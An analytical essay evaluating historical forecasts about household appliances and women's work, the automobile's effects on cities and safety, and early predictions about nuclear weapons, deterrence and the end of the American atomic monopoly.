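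This rise in standards is an example of rebound, in which people use the time or money they save on an activity to do more of it. According to Cowan, the average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. If laundry had sped up as much for her as it did for Mrs. Verett, the 1925 washing would have taken about 1.7 hours, and 6.2 hours would have been enough for nearly four times as much. This estimate is rough, and some of the extra washing was work that laundresses used to do.

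Ramey uses a simple model to explain why cheaper appliances need not reduce housework. A household can use them to keep the same standard in less time or to reach a higher one. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how far people replace housework hours with machines when machines become cheaper relative to wages. If it is above one, people move time from housework to paid work. If it is exactly one, the balance stays the same, and if it is below one, people spend more time on housework relative to paid work. She estimates that it was about 0.8 in the twentieth century, but calls the estimate only suggestive. Edison could therefore be right about what the machines would do and still be wrong about free time, because he assumed that faster washing would mean more of it without considering how people would respond.

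### The wider role

The prediction about women's wider role looks more accurate. Cowan reports that 24.8 per cent of married American women were in the labour force in 1950 and 50.1 per cent in 1980. *Women Have Always Worked, Often in the Formal Labor Force* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) reports that around 1900 women of working age spent about 50 hours a week on housework and a little under 10 on paid work. By 2023 they spent about the same time on each. Their total hours of work had hardly changed, so the time they no longer spent on housework went into jobs rather than the leisure that appliance advertisements had promised.

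Greenwood and colleagues argue that appliances were a major cause of the rise in women's paid work. They built a mathematical model in which each household decides when to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a job, then fed in the historical fall in appliance prices and the narrowing gap between men's and women's pay. The share of women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points in the model. Cheaper appliances alone produced 28 of those points, and the narrower pay gap alone produced 10. The rest came from the two together, because a woman can respond more easily to better pay if she has less to do at home. The main version of the model assumes that new appliances cut the hours of housework by a fixed amount, so rebound cannot use up any of the saving, but a more flexible version gave a similar result.

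Lugauer, León and Coen-Pirani (2010) also found some direct evidence that appliances helped bring married women into paid work. Using the American censuses of 1960 and 1970, they predicted each wife's chance of owning an appliance from the ownership rate among single women in her state. They did this because a wife with a job can more easily afford a washing machine, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Something else about those states, such as growing prosperity, may still have affected both appliance ownership and wives' employment.

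Timing is the main difficulty for this argument. Running water, electricity and the basic appliances mostly spread before 1950, but Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo (2024), in *Gendered Change*, found that women's work in the home stayed at about 40 hours a week until 1960 and then began a long fall. Counting unpaid work on family farms, they found that women's employment fell from 56 per cent in 1870 to 45 per cent in 1940, before rising to 74 per cent in 2019. The delay does not refute the argument by itself, since factories also took decades to gain much from electric motors, and dryers, dishwashers and no-iron fabrics came late. But the 1960s brought other changes too, including the contraceptive pill and the women's movement. Women clearly did not need appliances to join the labour force, since around 1900 it already included 46 per cent of working-age women in France and 49 per cent in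 Italy, against about 20 per cent in the United States.

Electricity may have helped women into jobs in a way that Edison did not mention in his forecast. Vidart (2021), in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, argues that electrification created more work for skilled women, and estimates that this explains a quarter of the rise in their participation in the labor force between 1880 and 1940. Cowan thinks most wives took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances made it physically possible to combine a full-time job with about 35 hours of housework a week. Vaccines and antibiotics also helped, in her view, by sparing mothers weeks of nursing sick children.

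Edison was therefore clearly right about the machines and the reduction in drudgery. He was wrong about free time for about half a century, and women's housework later fell partly because they took jobs, whereas he expected the free time to come first. He was right that women would have a wider role, but he gave no date for it, and the free time he expected from appliances was at most one of several causes.

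## The automobile

Edison was just as hopeful about the car. In June 1899 he said that a car costing no more than a carriage and team of horses would find a big market, and that he already pictured the horse as displaced, according to the Worcester Spy's *Progress of the Automobile*. Americans owned about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and nearly 27 million by 1930.

Many people agreed with him. The historian James Flink writes in *The Car Culture* that by 1903 most Americans expected the car to replace the horse soon, and he rejects the popular story that they greeted it with hostility. Few were as specific as Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, who said in late 1900 that within ten years the large cities would have more cars than they then had horses. He was probably a few years early. The whole country had 458,500 motor vehicles in 1910, while its cities had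 at least three million horses at the start of the century. But by 1917 there were almost five million cars, according to Scientific American's *The Motor Vehicle, 1917*.

Other people thought the car would remain a toy for the rich. The *Literary Digest* predicted in 1899 that cars would get cheaper but never become as common as bicycles. The prediction now appears in collections of failed forecasts, so it may not be typical. Flink found the "fad of the idle rich" label mainly among horse breeders and livery stable owners, who had a business to protect. They had some evidence, since the average price of cars from one large group of manufacturers rose from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905. Anyone extending that trend would not have foreseen the Model T, which Ford sold for $850 in 1908 and for under $300 by the mid-1920s. In Europe the car remained a status symbol for much longer. Flink attributes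 this to lower and less equal incomes, which left the biggest British manufacturer with too few customers to justify a moving assembly line until 1934.

### From travel speed to suburbs

Wells was more interested in what the car would do to cities. Under his rule of an hour's travel each way, a city's radius is the distance people can cover in an hour, so its maximum area grows with the square of their speed. A walking city, with a four-mile radius, can cover about 50 square miles, a city of horses at most about 200, and a city of motor buses at thirty miles an hour about 2,800. The motor-bus city therefore has seven and a half times the radius of the walking city and 56 times the area.

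Wells checked this kind of reasoning against the past. He thought English market towns stood eight to fifteen miles apart because a farmer had to get there, do his business and get home in daylight. He used the same reasoning to explain why railways had at first made cities more crowded. Trains brought more trade and people to the city, but hardly anyone could yet commute by train, so the newcomers squeezed into the same four-mile circle.

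Wells's argument was better than the one for dispersal by electricity. The forecasters of electrification showed that industry could spread out and mostly assumed that it would, whereas Wells asked what people would want to do with their new freedom. He thought that gardens, healthier air for children and the wish for a house of their own would draw people outwards, while shops, schools, doctors, theatres and a love of crowds would keep them near the centre. He expected telephones and cheap parcel delivery to reduce the need to live near shops, and schools and doctors to follow their customers to smaller centres. People would still love crowds, so theatres and fashionable shops would stay in the centre while homes moved out.

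The share of Americans living in suburbs rose from about 7 per cent in 1910 to half in 2000. There is fairly direct evidence that highways contributed to this shift. The economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18 per cent. The central cities he studied lost 17 per cent of their people between 1950 and 1990, and he calculated that they would have grown by about 8 per cent without the interstate highways. An hour also seems to have been a reasonable upper limit for the journey to work, which took the average American about 22 minutes in 1980 and 28 minutes in 2019.

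Wells deserves slightly more credit for his reasoning than for his boldness. He himself pointed out that the 1901 census already showed people moving outwards, and Flink reports that American enthusiasts soon came to expect a boom in suburban property. Wells added an explanation and a much larger estimate of how far people would spread.

He correctly predicted many details of the roads, including good asphalt, separate carriageways for each direction, bridges in place of level crossings, and restaurants and repair shops along the way. He expected railways to survive by carrying coal and other heavy goods. But he also expected bus companies to build the fast roads, and America and Germany to have thousands of miles of them by 1910. A private motor road opened on Long Island in 1908, but Germany built its network in the 1930s, and governments built most of the rest. Britain lagged behind, as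 he expected, and opened its first motorway in 1958.

Wells's worst errors were about the size of cities. He thought it "fairly safe" that St Petersburg and Berlin, as well as London, would go well over twenty million people. In 2000 St Petersburg had fewer than five million and Berlin about three and a half million, and both fall short of his forecast under any plausible boundary. He was even more confident that Hankow, now part of the Chinese city of Wuhan, would reach forty million, but Wuhan had about eight million. Travel times can show how widely a given population will spread, but not how large it will be. Size depended on births, wars and governments, and Wells wrote that he was deliberately ignoring national boundaries at this stage of the book. He also admitted that he had found no data for setting an upper limit on a city's population.

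He also wrongly expected that once people could live almost anywhere, speculative builders would lose their hold over them and many would design their own homes. Instead, cheap land within driving distance let builders work on a far larger scale. Levitt and Sons put up more than 17,000 similar houses on Long Island between 1947 and 1951. He expected the telephone to empty the offices, but only about 6 per cent of American workers mainly worked from home in 2019. The pandemic raised the share to about 14 per cent in 2023. He imagined moving platforms in London's underground tunnels, each four miles an hour faster than the one beside it, up to 28 miles an hour. These were never built, though slow ones now carry people through airports, a use he did not foresee.

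Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, scored the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* for the magazine *The Futurist* in 2007. He judged about 80 per cent of them at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. He also listed serious misses, including the book's failure to foresee the spread of paid work among women and the continued strength of the major religions.

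These percentages are weak evidence of how well people can forecast. Crabtree was an admirer who picked a book already known for its successes, and his title calls its forecasts "remarkable". Wells wrote in continuous prose and often mixed forecasts with proposals, so Crabtree had to decide what counted as one prediction, and nobody else graded them. He was lenient about size, treating an error of a half or a third in a city's population as not bad for a forecast a hundred years ahead. He also had no baseline to separate easy predictions from hard ones, so Wells gets credit for predicting that machines would become the main means of waging war, which was much easier to foresee in 1901 than the shape of London. Another grader with a stricter rule could easily have given a much lower score.

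### Clean, quiet streets

The most common promise about the car was that it would clean up the city, where horses fouled the streets. London in the 1890s had about 300,000 horses, which produced about 1,000 tons of dung a day, according to Michigan Public (2015). American Heritage's *Urban Pollution* reports that the average city horse produced 22 pounds of manure a day. New York removed 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880. Dried dung blew into people's eyes and lungs, and flies that bred in it spread disease.

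*The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a newspaper article of August 1899, predicted that rubber tyres on smooth asphalt would end the clatter of hooves and iron wheels. Street cleaning would practically cease to be a problem, and people would no longer need to go to the country for rest. *Scientific American* wrote in the same year that clean, odourless streets with vehicles moving "swiftly and noiselessly" would remove much of the strain of city life. In 1896 it had also predicted freer traffic, arguing that motor vehicles could pass one another at will, while streetcars on rails got in everyone's way. Other enthusiasts pointed out that a car took up only half the space of a horse and carriage.

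Forecasters were right that streets would have less dung because cars would replace horses. American Heritage reports that as cars and trucks took over, streets became cleaner, flies became far fewer and goods moved more cheaply. At first traffic also moved faster. The forecasts of quiet and free-flowing traffic failed because forecasters compared one car with one carriage, instead of comparing the streets of a city full of car owners with those of a city where few people kept a horse. The problem was foreseeable, since the 1899 newspaper article also predicted that "every man will have his own automobile". Milwaukee had 12,500 horses for 350,000 people in 1907, or one for every 28. By 1930 the United States had about one motor vehicle for every 4.6 people. At that rate a city of 350,000 would have had about 76,000 vehicles, six times as many as Milwaukee had horses.

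The article's forecast of quiet and clean air also depended on electric cars, which it predicted would become the most common kind and would charge at coin-operated points in the street. Electric cars had nearly disappeared by the 1930s, and street charging became common only in the twenty-first century.

Some of the case against the horse relied on poor accounting. Harold Bolce calculated in 1908 that horses cost New York about $100 million a year. He blamed them for 20,000 deaths a year from diseases carried in dust, put a price on those lives, and added the costs of hospitals, street cleaning and traffic jams. He did not make a similar estimate for cars.

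A much more famous forecast about horses is apocryphal. In the usual version, a writer in *The Times* of London predicted in 1894 that nine feet of manure would bury every street within fifty years, and an international planning conference in 1898 broke up early because nobody could find a solution. The story is used to show that new technology solves problems that look hopeless. But no one has found the article. The Attic of Gallimaufry (2020), a website that investigated the story, traces it to an essay published in 2004, and *The Times* denied in 2018 that it had printed the prediction. 99% Invisible repeated the story of the crisis and the conference in *The Big Crapple* but has since withdrawn it as unsubstantiated. Without evidence that anyone made the prediction, it should not count as a failure of nineteenth-century forecasting.

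### Who foresaw the harms

Flink writes that people at the time did not foresee the long-term harms of mass car ownership, and American Heritage calls the car's promoters "extremely shortsighted". That criticism is fair to the promoters, but other people warned of several of the harms, some of them very early. The figures below on American vehicles and road deaths give an idea of how early. They are rounded from federal records, except for the 1910 vehicle count, which is Flink's.

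| Year | Motor vehicles (millions) | Road deaths | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.008 | 36 | 45 |
| 1910 | 0.46 | 1,600 | 35 |
| 1920 | 9.2 | 12,200 | 13 |
| 1930 | 26.7 | 31,200 | 12 |
| 1940 | 32.5 | 32,900 | 10 |
| 1950 | 49.2 | 33,200 | 7 |
| 1960 | 73.9 | 36,400 | 5 |
| 1970 | 108.4 | 52,600 | 5 |

People complained about dangerous driving almost at once. The Long Island Protective Society formed to enforce the speed law in September 1902, when the country had only about 23,000 motor vehicles. Its lawyer accepted that the car was "with us to stay" and blamed reckless drivers. Many enthusiasts expected cars to be safer than horses because they had better brakes and did not panic. They were partly right, since deaths per vehicle fell by almost nine tenths between 1900 and 1970. But the number of vehicles grew so fast that total deaths rose more than a thousandfold.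 None of the early critics Flink quotes predicted an increase on that scale.

Early enthusiasts did not predict that pedestrians would lose the use of the street. Wells thought city centres would become places for walking, with covered pavements and no horses. In his day, children still played in the streets and people crossed wherever they liked. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) cites protests including readers' letters that a Milwaukee newspaper printed in 1920 under the heading "Where Can the Kiddies Play?"

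The historian Peter Norton argues that the motor industry and its allies deliberately worked to change what people thought streets were for. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared that publicity about deaths would bring "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes how Hayes responded by trying to persuade people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". In 1923 Cincinnati voted on whether to make owners fit devices that would limit their cars to 25 miles an hour. The motor trade campaigned against the proposal, and it lost heavily. Promoters of the car also spread the word "jaywalker" to ridicule people who crossed in the wrong place. Norton, quoted by the University of Virginia (2006), says that by 1930 most people agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were chiefly for motor traffic.

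A forecaster in 1900 could have worked out that cars, children and pedestrians would compete for the same space. Predicting who would win was much harder, because the outcome depended on a political fight that had not yet started.

Wells saw that building roads might not cure traffic jams, writing in 1901 that each new artery meant "a series of new whirlpools of traffic". He argued that wider streets would pour more vehicles into the same junctions, and that the rising value of the remaining land would make further widening ruinously expensive. He deserves credit for the direction but only part of the mechanism, because he did not argue that new roads fill up by attracting more driving. The economist Anthony Downs set out that argument in 1962, when Americans already had nearly 80 million vehicles. If a new expressway is faster, drivers switch to it from other routes, other times of day and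 public transport until it is slow again at rush hour. This is the same rebound effect that led people to use the time washing machines saved to do more washing. In 2011 Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that driving in American cities rose roughly in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes.

Wells also complained of the "exasperating trail of stench" behind the cars of 1901, but he assumed that engineers would very soon produce an engine that did not smell. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave the best early warning about exhaust after oil companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. In 1925, when the United States had about 20 million vehicles, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He was right that leaded petrol would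 spread and that the slow onset of poisoning would delay action. The United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

Smog was harder to predict. When a thick, stinging haze settled on Los Angeles in 1943, many residents blamed a chemical factory. Around 1950, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight was turning gases from cars and refineries into ozone. A forecaster in 1900 could have expected many cars to produce a lot of fumes, but could not have predicted this kind of smog because nobody yet knew the chemistry behind it.

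Early warnings about oil were badly timed. In 1919 David White, chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, thought American oil production would soon peak, possibly within three years, and that the country would need foreign supplies. Production more than doubled over the next ten years. The United States became a net importer of oil in the late 1940s, and an Arab embargo in 1973 showed how much it depended on other countries. White was right that demand from cars would outgrow domestic supply, but an official who relied on his dates would have prepared for a shortage decades too soon.

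Anyone who searches old writing for a warning about a known harm will probably find one, so these examples do not show that the harms were generally foreseeable. Henderson's warning is the most impressive because he explained how the harm would escape notice, and did so while the industry was publicly arguing that its product was safe.

### Futurama

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors presented a forecast of America in 1960. Its exhibit, Futurama, was an enormous model designed by Norman Bel Geddes, which nearly 30,000 visitors a day viewed from moving armchairs. In the forecast, fourteen-lane highways crossed the country, with lanes for 50, 75 and 100 miles an hour, and radio signals kept cars a safe distance apart. In the city, people walked on raised pavements above the traffic.

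Congress approved a 41,000-mile network of fast highways in 1956, and builders had finished part of it by 1960, so the broad forecast was right and fairly well timed. The prediction that cars would be spaced automatically was decades too early, and almost no city raised its pavements. The model also replaced slums with parks and towers without showing what would happen to the residents. The federal government later estimated that highway building displaced more than a million people.

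It is hard to know how much foresight went into Futurama, because General Motors needed roads to sell more cars. Its head, Alfred Sloan, had set up a lobby group for highway users in 1932. The columnist Walter Lippmann wrote that the company had spent a small fortune to convince Americans that, to enjoy its privately made cars, they would have to rebuild their cities and highways with public money. Officials at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, who had less to gain, reached a similar conclusion in the same year as the fair. They counted traffic and found that few drivers crossed the country and that the worst congestion was in and around cities. They recommended 26,700 miles of toll-free highways that would run into cities as well as between them. Their report was a better guide than Futurama to how Americans would use the new roads, though far fewer people saw it.

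## Nuclear weapons: what was foreseen by 1946

Unlike forecasts about the car, the first serious forecasts about nuclear weapons came before anyone had built one. Most of the others followed within months of the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. By early 1946, forecasters had predicted that there would be no adequate defence against the bomb, the American monopoly would be short, an arms race would follow, and fear of retaliation might stop the great powers from using the bomb on one another. They were largely right, but several also made serious mistakes, and other well-informed people disagreed with them.

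### Two stories and a memorandum

H. G. Wells gave the atomic bomb its name in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). He had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on radium, so he knew that atoms held far more energy than any explosive, but nobody yet knew how to release it. In the novel, airmen drop the bombs by hand, no fortification can resist them, and governments attack because they fear being attacked first. The war, set in the 1950s, ruins some two hundred cities, and the surviving leaders then create a world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

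The physics was much firmer by March 1940, when two refugee scientists in Birmingham wrote a secret paper for the British government. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) relied on published research into uranium fission, which chemists in Berlin had discovered just over a year earlier. They concluded that a bomb was possible, that Germany might already be working on one, and that no shelter would protect people on a large scale. They thought the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

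Frisch and Peierls's numbers were much less accurate. They thought about a pound of the right kind of uranium would explode, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds. They hoped to separate enough in several months and thought a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention. The Americans needed years, and one of their separation buildings was half a mile long. Frisch and Peierls had warned that the critical size was the one real uncertainty, and that a larger size would make the bomb harder to build.

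The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* equates the counter-threat with mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. That gives Frisch and Peierls slightly too much credit. They saw that a country could answer a nuclear threat with one of its own, but they did not ask whether its bombs would survive a first strike, or what would happen once both sides had them.

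Robert Heinlein knew only the public reports on fission, not this secret work, when he published his story "Solution Unsatisfactory" in May 1941. In the story, American scientists fail to make a bomb but produce a deadly radioactive dust, which Britain uses on Berlin. The American government realises that there is no defence and that other countries will soon make the dust too. After a short war with a Eurasian power, one American officer controls the world through an international force that holds all the dust. Heinlein was wrong about the type of weapon, but he foresaw the problem that an American monopoly would not last long.

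Under the rule for fiction, neither plot counts as a forecast by itself. But Wells argued for a world state in his nonfiction for decades, and Heinlein made a similar case in essays after Hiroshima, so it is fair to grade them on that part of their plots.

### Warnings from inside the project

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the British and American atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. His open letter to the United Nations (Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*) describes his July 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt, in which he warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". In March 1945 he added that simpler production methods would probably come soon and would let any large industrial nation make nuclear weapons.

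Bohr was right about the danger but much too hopeful about the remedy. He thought that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would cooperate loyally if approached early. Nobody tested this. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, 1944). By 1950 Bohr accepted that talks on control had failed, and blamed a lack of trust.

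American officials disagreed about what the bomb would do for their country. On 23 April 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote that a continued American lead would greatly increase the chances of world peace (Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Two days later, Secretary of War Stimson told President Truman that the United States was practically certain to lose its unique position, though no other nation could match it for some years (Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

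The fullest forecast from inside the project came that June, five weeks before the first test. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory including Szilard, argued against an unannounced attack on Japan. They said that the basic physics was common knowledge and that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years, however well the Americans kept their secrets. They also thought that controlling the uranium would not work, because the Soviet Union had a fifth of the world's land and was very likely to have large deposits. Unless governments reached an agreement, they expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration.

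The committee then argued that having more bombs would not by itself make the United States safe. An enemy afraid of falling behind might strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand, and it would be difficult to retaliate by air against a country with scattered industry. The committee concluded that the only alternative to international control was to scatter American industry and the population of the big cities, so that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The Chicago scientists admitted that the difficulties were staggering. Pinchot and Ford had hoped for a similar scattering of industry, but through electricity rather than fear of attack. Americans did move to the suburbs in the following decades, but mostly for the reasons Wells had given in 1901.

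Even these insiders underestimated the bomb itself. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the test in July 1945 reached that size. Groves thought bombs might ultimately reach 100,000 tons. In 1952 an American hydrogen bomb released the energy of about ten million tons of TNT.

### How long the monopoly would last

The most precise question in the record of early nuclear forecasts is when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. People with good information gave widely different answers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

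| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time others would need |
|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years to overcome the head start, 8–10 to draw even |
| James Chadwick, British physicist | 1945 | 5 years, for any nation with the raw materials |
| Leslie Groves | 1945 | About 20 years |
| W. R. G. Baker, General Electric | October 1945 | No other nation had the resources |
| Bernard Brodie, Yale | February 1946 | 5–10 years, for production in quantity |
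| Central Intelligence Agency | July 1949 | Most probably until mid-1953 |

Chadwick's estimate appeared in TIME, and Baker's comes from *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), edited by the naval theorist Bernard Brodie. The book also reports that Groves told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for his generation's grandchildren, not for his generation itself. When he heard that the project's scientists almost unanimously disagreed, he replied that they did not understand the problem. He thought the difficulty was engineering, and that the Soviet Union did not have enough engineers or industrial laboratories.

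Brodie answered that copying is much easier than inventing. The Americans had tried five methods of making the explosive material because they did not know which would work, and all five did. An official American account, published within days of Hiroshima, described the methods in general terms. Another country could choose one method, put its best people on it and spend perhaps less than half as much. Brodie gave the example of Japan, which had built superb torpedoes before the war by concentrating on them, though most of its other naval weapons were inferior to American ones.

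Groves's estimate was about five times too long, while the Franck committee's was almost exactly right. The committee was partly lucky, because it had not allowed for spies. Soviet spies passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The Soviet Union tested a design of its own in 1951, so without espionage the committee's estimate would probably have been about two years too short, and Groves's still more than a decade too long. The committee was also right about uranium, since the Soviet Union found plenty in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany.

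Its second date is harder to grade because by 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb similar to the American ones but had only about 200 nuclear weapons to America's 2,400. The Soviet Union did not catch up in numbers until the late 1970s.

### A peace that is no peace

George Orwell wrote *You and the Atom Bomb* in October 1945 from newspaper reports, without access to secrets. He had gathered from Truman's remarks that the bomb was extremely expensive and that perhaps only three or four countries could make it. He reasoned that costly weapons strengthen large states, while cheap ones such as rifles give ordinary people a chance, so the world would belong to two or three "monstrous super-states". Since none could conquer the others, they would probably agree tacitly never to use the bomb against one another. Large-scale wars would end, and a permanent "cold war" would follow. The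 essay was one of the first to use that phrase in this sense.

Orwell forecast relations between the great powers remarkably well, at a time when many people expected either world government or ruin. His forecast for everyone else was poor. He thought subject peoples would lose all power to revolt, but membership of the United Nations rose from 51 countries in 1945 to 127 in 1970, mostly because colonies became independent. His own rule explains some of the error, because rifles remained available and rebels in Algeria and Vietnam used them against states that had nuclear weapons or would soon have them. He also expected a third super-state in East Asia and an order as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) notes that he did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed.

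The economist Jacob Viner drew a different conclusion about small countries. According to an outline from Stanford University, he thought that a small country would again be "more than a cipher", provided it was big enough to produce bombs. Few small countries ever produced them, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but one of those, North Korea, fits his description well. In a paper he gave in November 1945, since reprinted (Viner (2024), in *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*), Viner also argued that striking first would gain a country little, because if both sides lost their cities, it would hardly matter who lost them a few hours earlier.

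### The argument for deterrence

Brodie put the case for deterrence most fully. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* describes him as a 35-year-old Yale professor who dropped sea power for nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. He had no secret information. His argument runs as follows:

1. **One to ten bombs can destroy any city.** Destroying a nation's cities also destroys most of its industry.
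2. **No defence is good enough.** On the best day of the defence of London against German flying bombs, the British shot down 97 out of 101. Four atomic bombs would still have wrecked the city.
3. **Distance gives no safety.** A bomber able to fly 6,000 miles non-stop could wage an ordinary bombing campaign only against targets less than 1,500 miles away, because it had to carry a heavy load of bombs and return. With a single atomic bomb and no return trip, it could use almost its whole range. In November 1945 an American bomber flew non-stop from Guam to Washington, about 8,200 miles.
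4. **Extra bombs soon stop mattering.** If 2,000 are enough to destroy either country, a side with 6,000 gains little from the other 4,000.
5. **More than one country will have the bomb.** The American monopoly will end within a few years.

The second premise depends on simple probability. If ten bombers attack a city and the defenders have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. To bring that below 10 per cent, the defenders would need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each bomber.

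Many people concluded from such premises that the attacker would always win. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "a weapon for aggressors". But Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, pointed out that this conclusion assumes the attacker need not fear retaliation. The attacker's cities are just as hard to defend, so if enough of the victim's bombs survive the first blow, the attacker loses its own cities hours or days later, and no victory is worth that. The attacker could not expect to stay anonymous either, because a serious quarrel would come before any attack.

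Retaliation also does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose victory is worth *G* to the attacker, losing its cities would do it harm *L*, and it puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Attacking makes no sense if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If *L* is twenty times *G*, any chance above 5 per cent is enough to deter it. Brodie made the same point without symbols when he wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact".

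Brodie therefore thought it most important that the bombs survive. He wanted them kept underground at many scattered sites, with separate communications and a commander who could act if the government was destroyed. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on it must be to avert them.

The Franck committee had accepted nearly all the same premises as Brodie and expected a surprise attack, but they disagreed over whether a country could protect its means of retaliation. The committee assumed that an attack would badly weaken a country's ability to retaliate, and looked for safety in moving the cities. Brodie saw that bombs would be far easier to protect than people.

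Brodie was largely right about the direction of events. Both superpowers spent heavily on forces that could survive a first strike, in underground silos and at sea, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is harder to judge whether fear of retaliation kept the peace, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. Brodie also qualified his forecast, saying that the bomb did not make war impossible, that reckless rulers might ignore the danger, and that an aggressor might use fear of the bomb to blackmail weaker countries.

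Arms Control Wonk (2014) rates nobody as more prescient about the nuclear future than Brodie, but grants that some of his predictions were wrong. He doubted that bombs would become enormously more powerful, either soon or later, but the hydrogen bomb arrived six years afterwards. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the energy released, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful has only ten times the radius of destruction. Brodie thought this was a reason to build more bombs instead of enormous ones. He also expected the navy to play a small part in nuclear war, but from 1960 submarines carried the missiles that were hardest to destroy. Neither mistake damaged his main argument, and the submarines strengthened it.

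### One world or none

Other writers drew a starker conclusion. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), published less than two weeks after Hiroshima, was subtitled "One World or None". The philosopher Bertrand Russell was already arguing for forcing the world into a single government, according to an edition of his article at McMaster University. He also correctly predicted that the United States would not hand its atomic secrets to an international body.

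The argument for world government was that sovereign states always go to war eventually, that the next great war would destroy civilisation, and that only a world government could therefore save it. The weak step is the first, which assumes that the bomb would not change how willing the great powers were to fight each other. Orwell and Brodie questioned this assumption. Brodie also complained that people who argued for world government on an "or else" basis never asked whether it was feasible.

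Neither world government nor annihilation has come. The disaster could still be only late, since the argument contains no date. But the choice was supposed to be urgent, and the argument left out the possibility that rival states would have nuclear weapons for more than eighty years. Wells made a similar mistake, except that he expected the war to come first and frighten the survivors into a world state. Two world wars produced the League of Nations and the United Nations, but governments kept their armies and their independence after both.

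Some people expected a single armed power to bring peace instead. Nicolson (1947), in *Marginal Comment*, recalled arguing in a novel fifteen years earlier that the only country with an irresistible weapon could impose its will on the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

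### Why these forecasts did well

Selection bias is a worry, since historians remember Brodie and the Franck committee partly because they were right. The problem is worst for fiction, where Wells and Heinlein are two writers picked from a very large number. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction*, stories about atomic weapons were common in the 1920s and 1930s, and for every correct prediction in the genre a dozen were wrong.

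The nonfiction forecasts can be tested better, because Brodie and his colleagues quoted the people they disagreed with. Admiral Chester Nimitz thought some defence against the bomb would appear, since one always had against earlier weapons, and Truman told Congress much the same. The Canadian general A. G. L. McNaughton said the means of countering the bomb were already in sight. Some American air force officers dismissed Hiroshima as the equivalent of two days of ordinary bombing. The chemist Harold Urey made the opposite mistake of thinking an enemy could defeat the United States by leaving twenty bombs in trunks at railway stations.

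So the successful forecasts ruled out things that informed people believed, but the forecasters were not alone in their views. In October 1945 Truman reported that scientists were practically unanimous that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign research could catch up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advised the American government on international control in March 1946, also treated the end of the American monopoly as inevitable. A poll of physicists would have given a good answer on whether the monopoly would last.

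Forecasters may also have predicted what suited them. Scientists who wanted international control had a reason to say secrecy would fail, and Groves, who was in charge of the secrets, had a reason to say it would work. TIME noticed the same pattern among governments and politicians, writing that "those who had the power favored keeping it". Since both sides had such motives, the motives cannot explain why one side was right.

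The problem was also unusually simple. The laws of physics limited what a defence could do, and no later invention has done much to change that. Only two or three countries mattered at first, and their leaders had an obvious interest in not losing their cities. The most important forecasts covered only the next five or ten years. Orwell's reasoning failed when the outcome depended on many more people, as it did in the colonies.

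Working on the Manhattan Project gave forecasters only a limited advantage. Groves knew more about building a bomb than almost anyone, but he badly misjudged how long other countries would need to build one. The Chicago scientists estimated that time correctly but, like Oppenheimer, wrongly expected a surprise attack. The best forecasts of how governments would behave came from Orwell, Viner and Brodie, who had no secret information and had spent years thinking about states and war.

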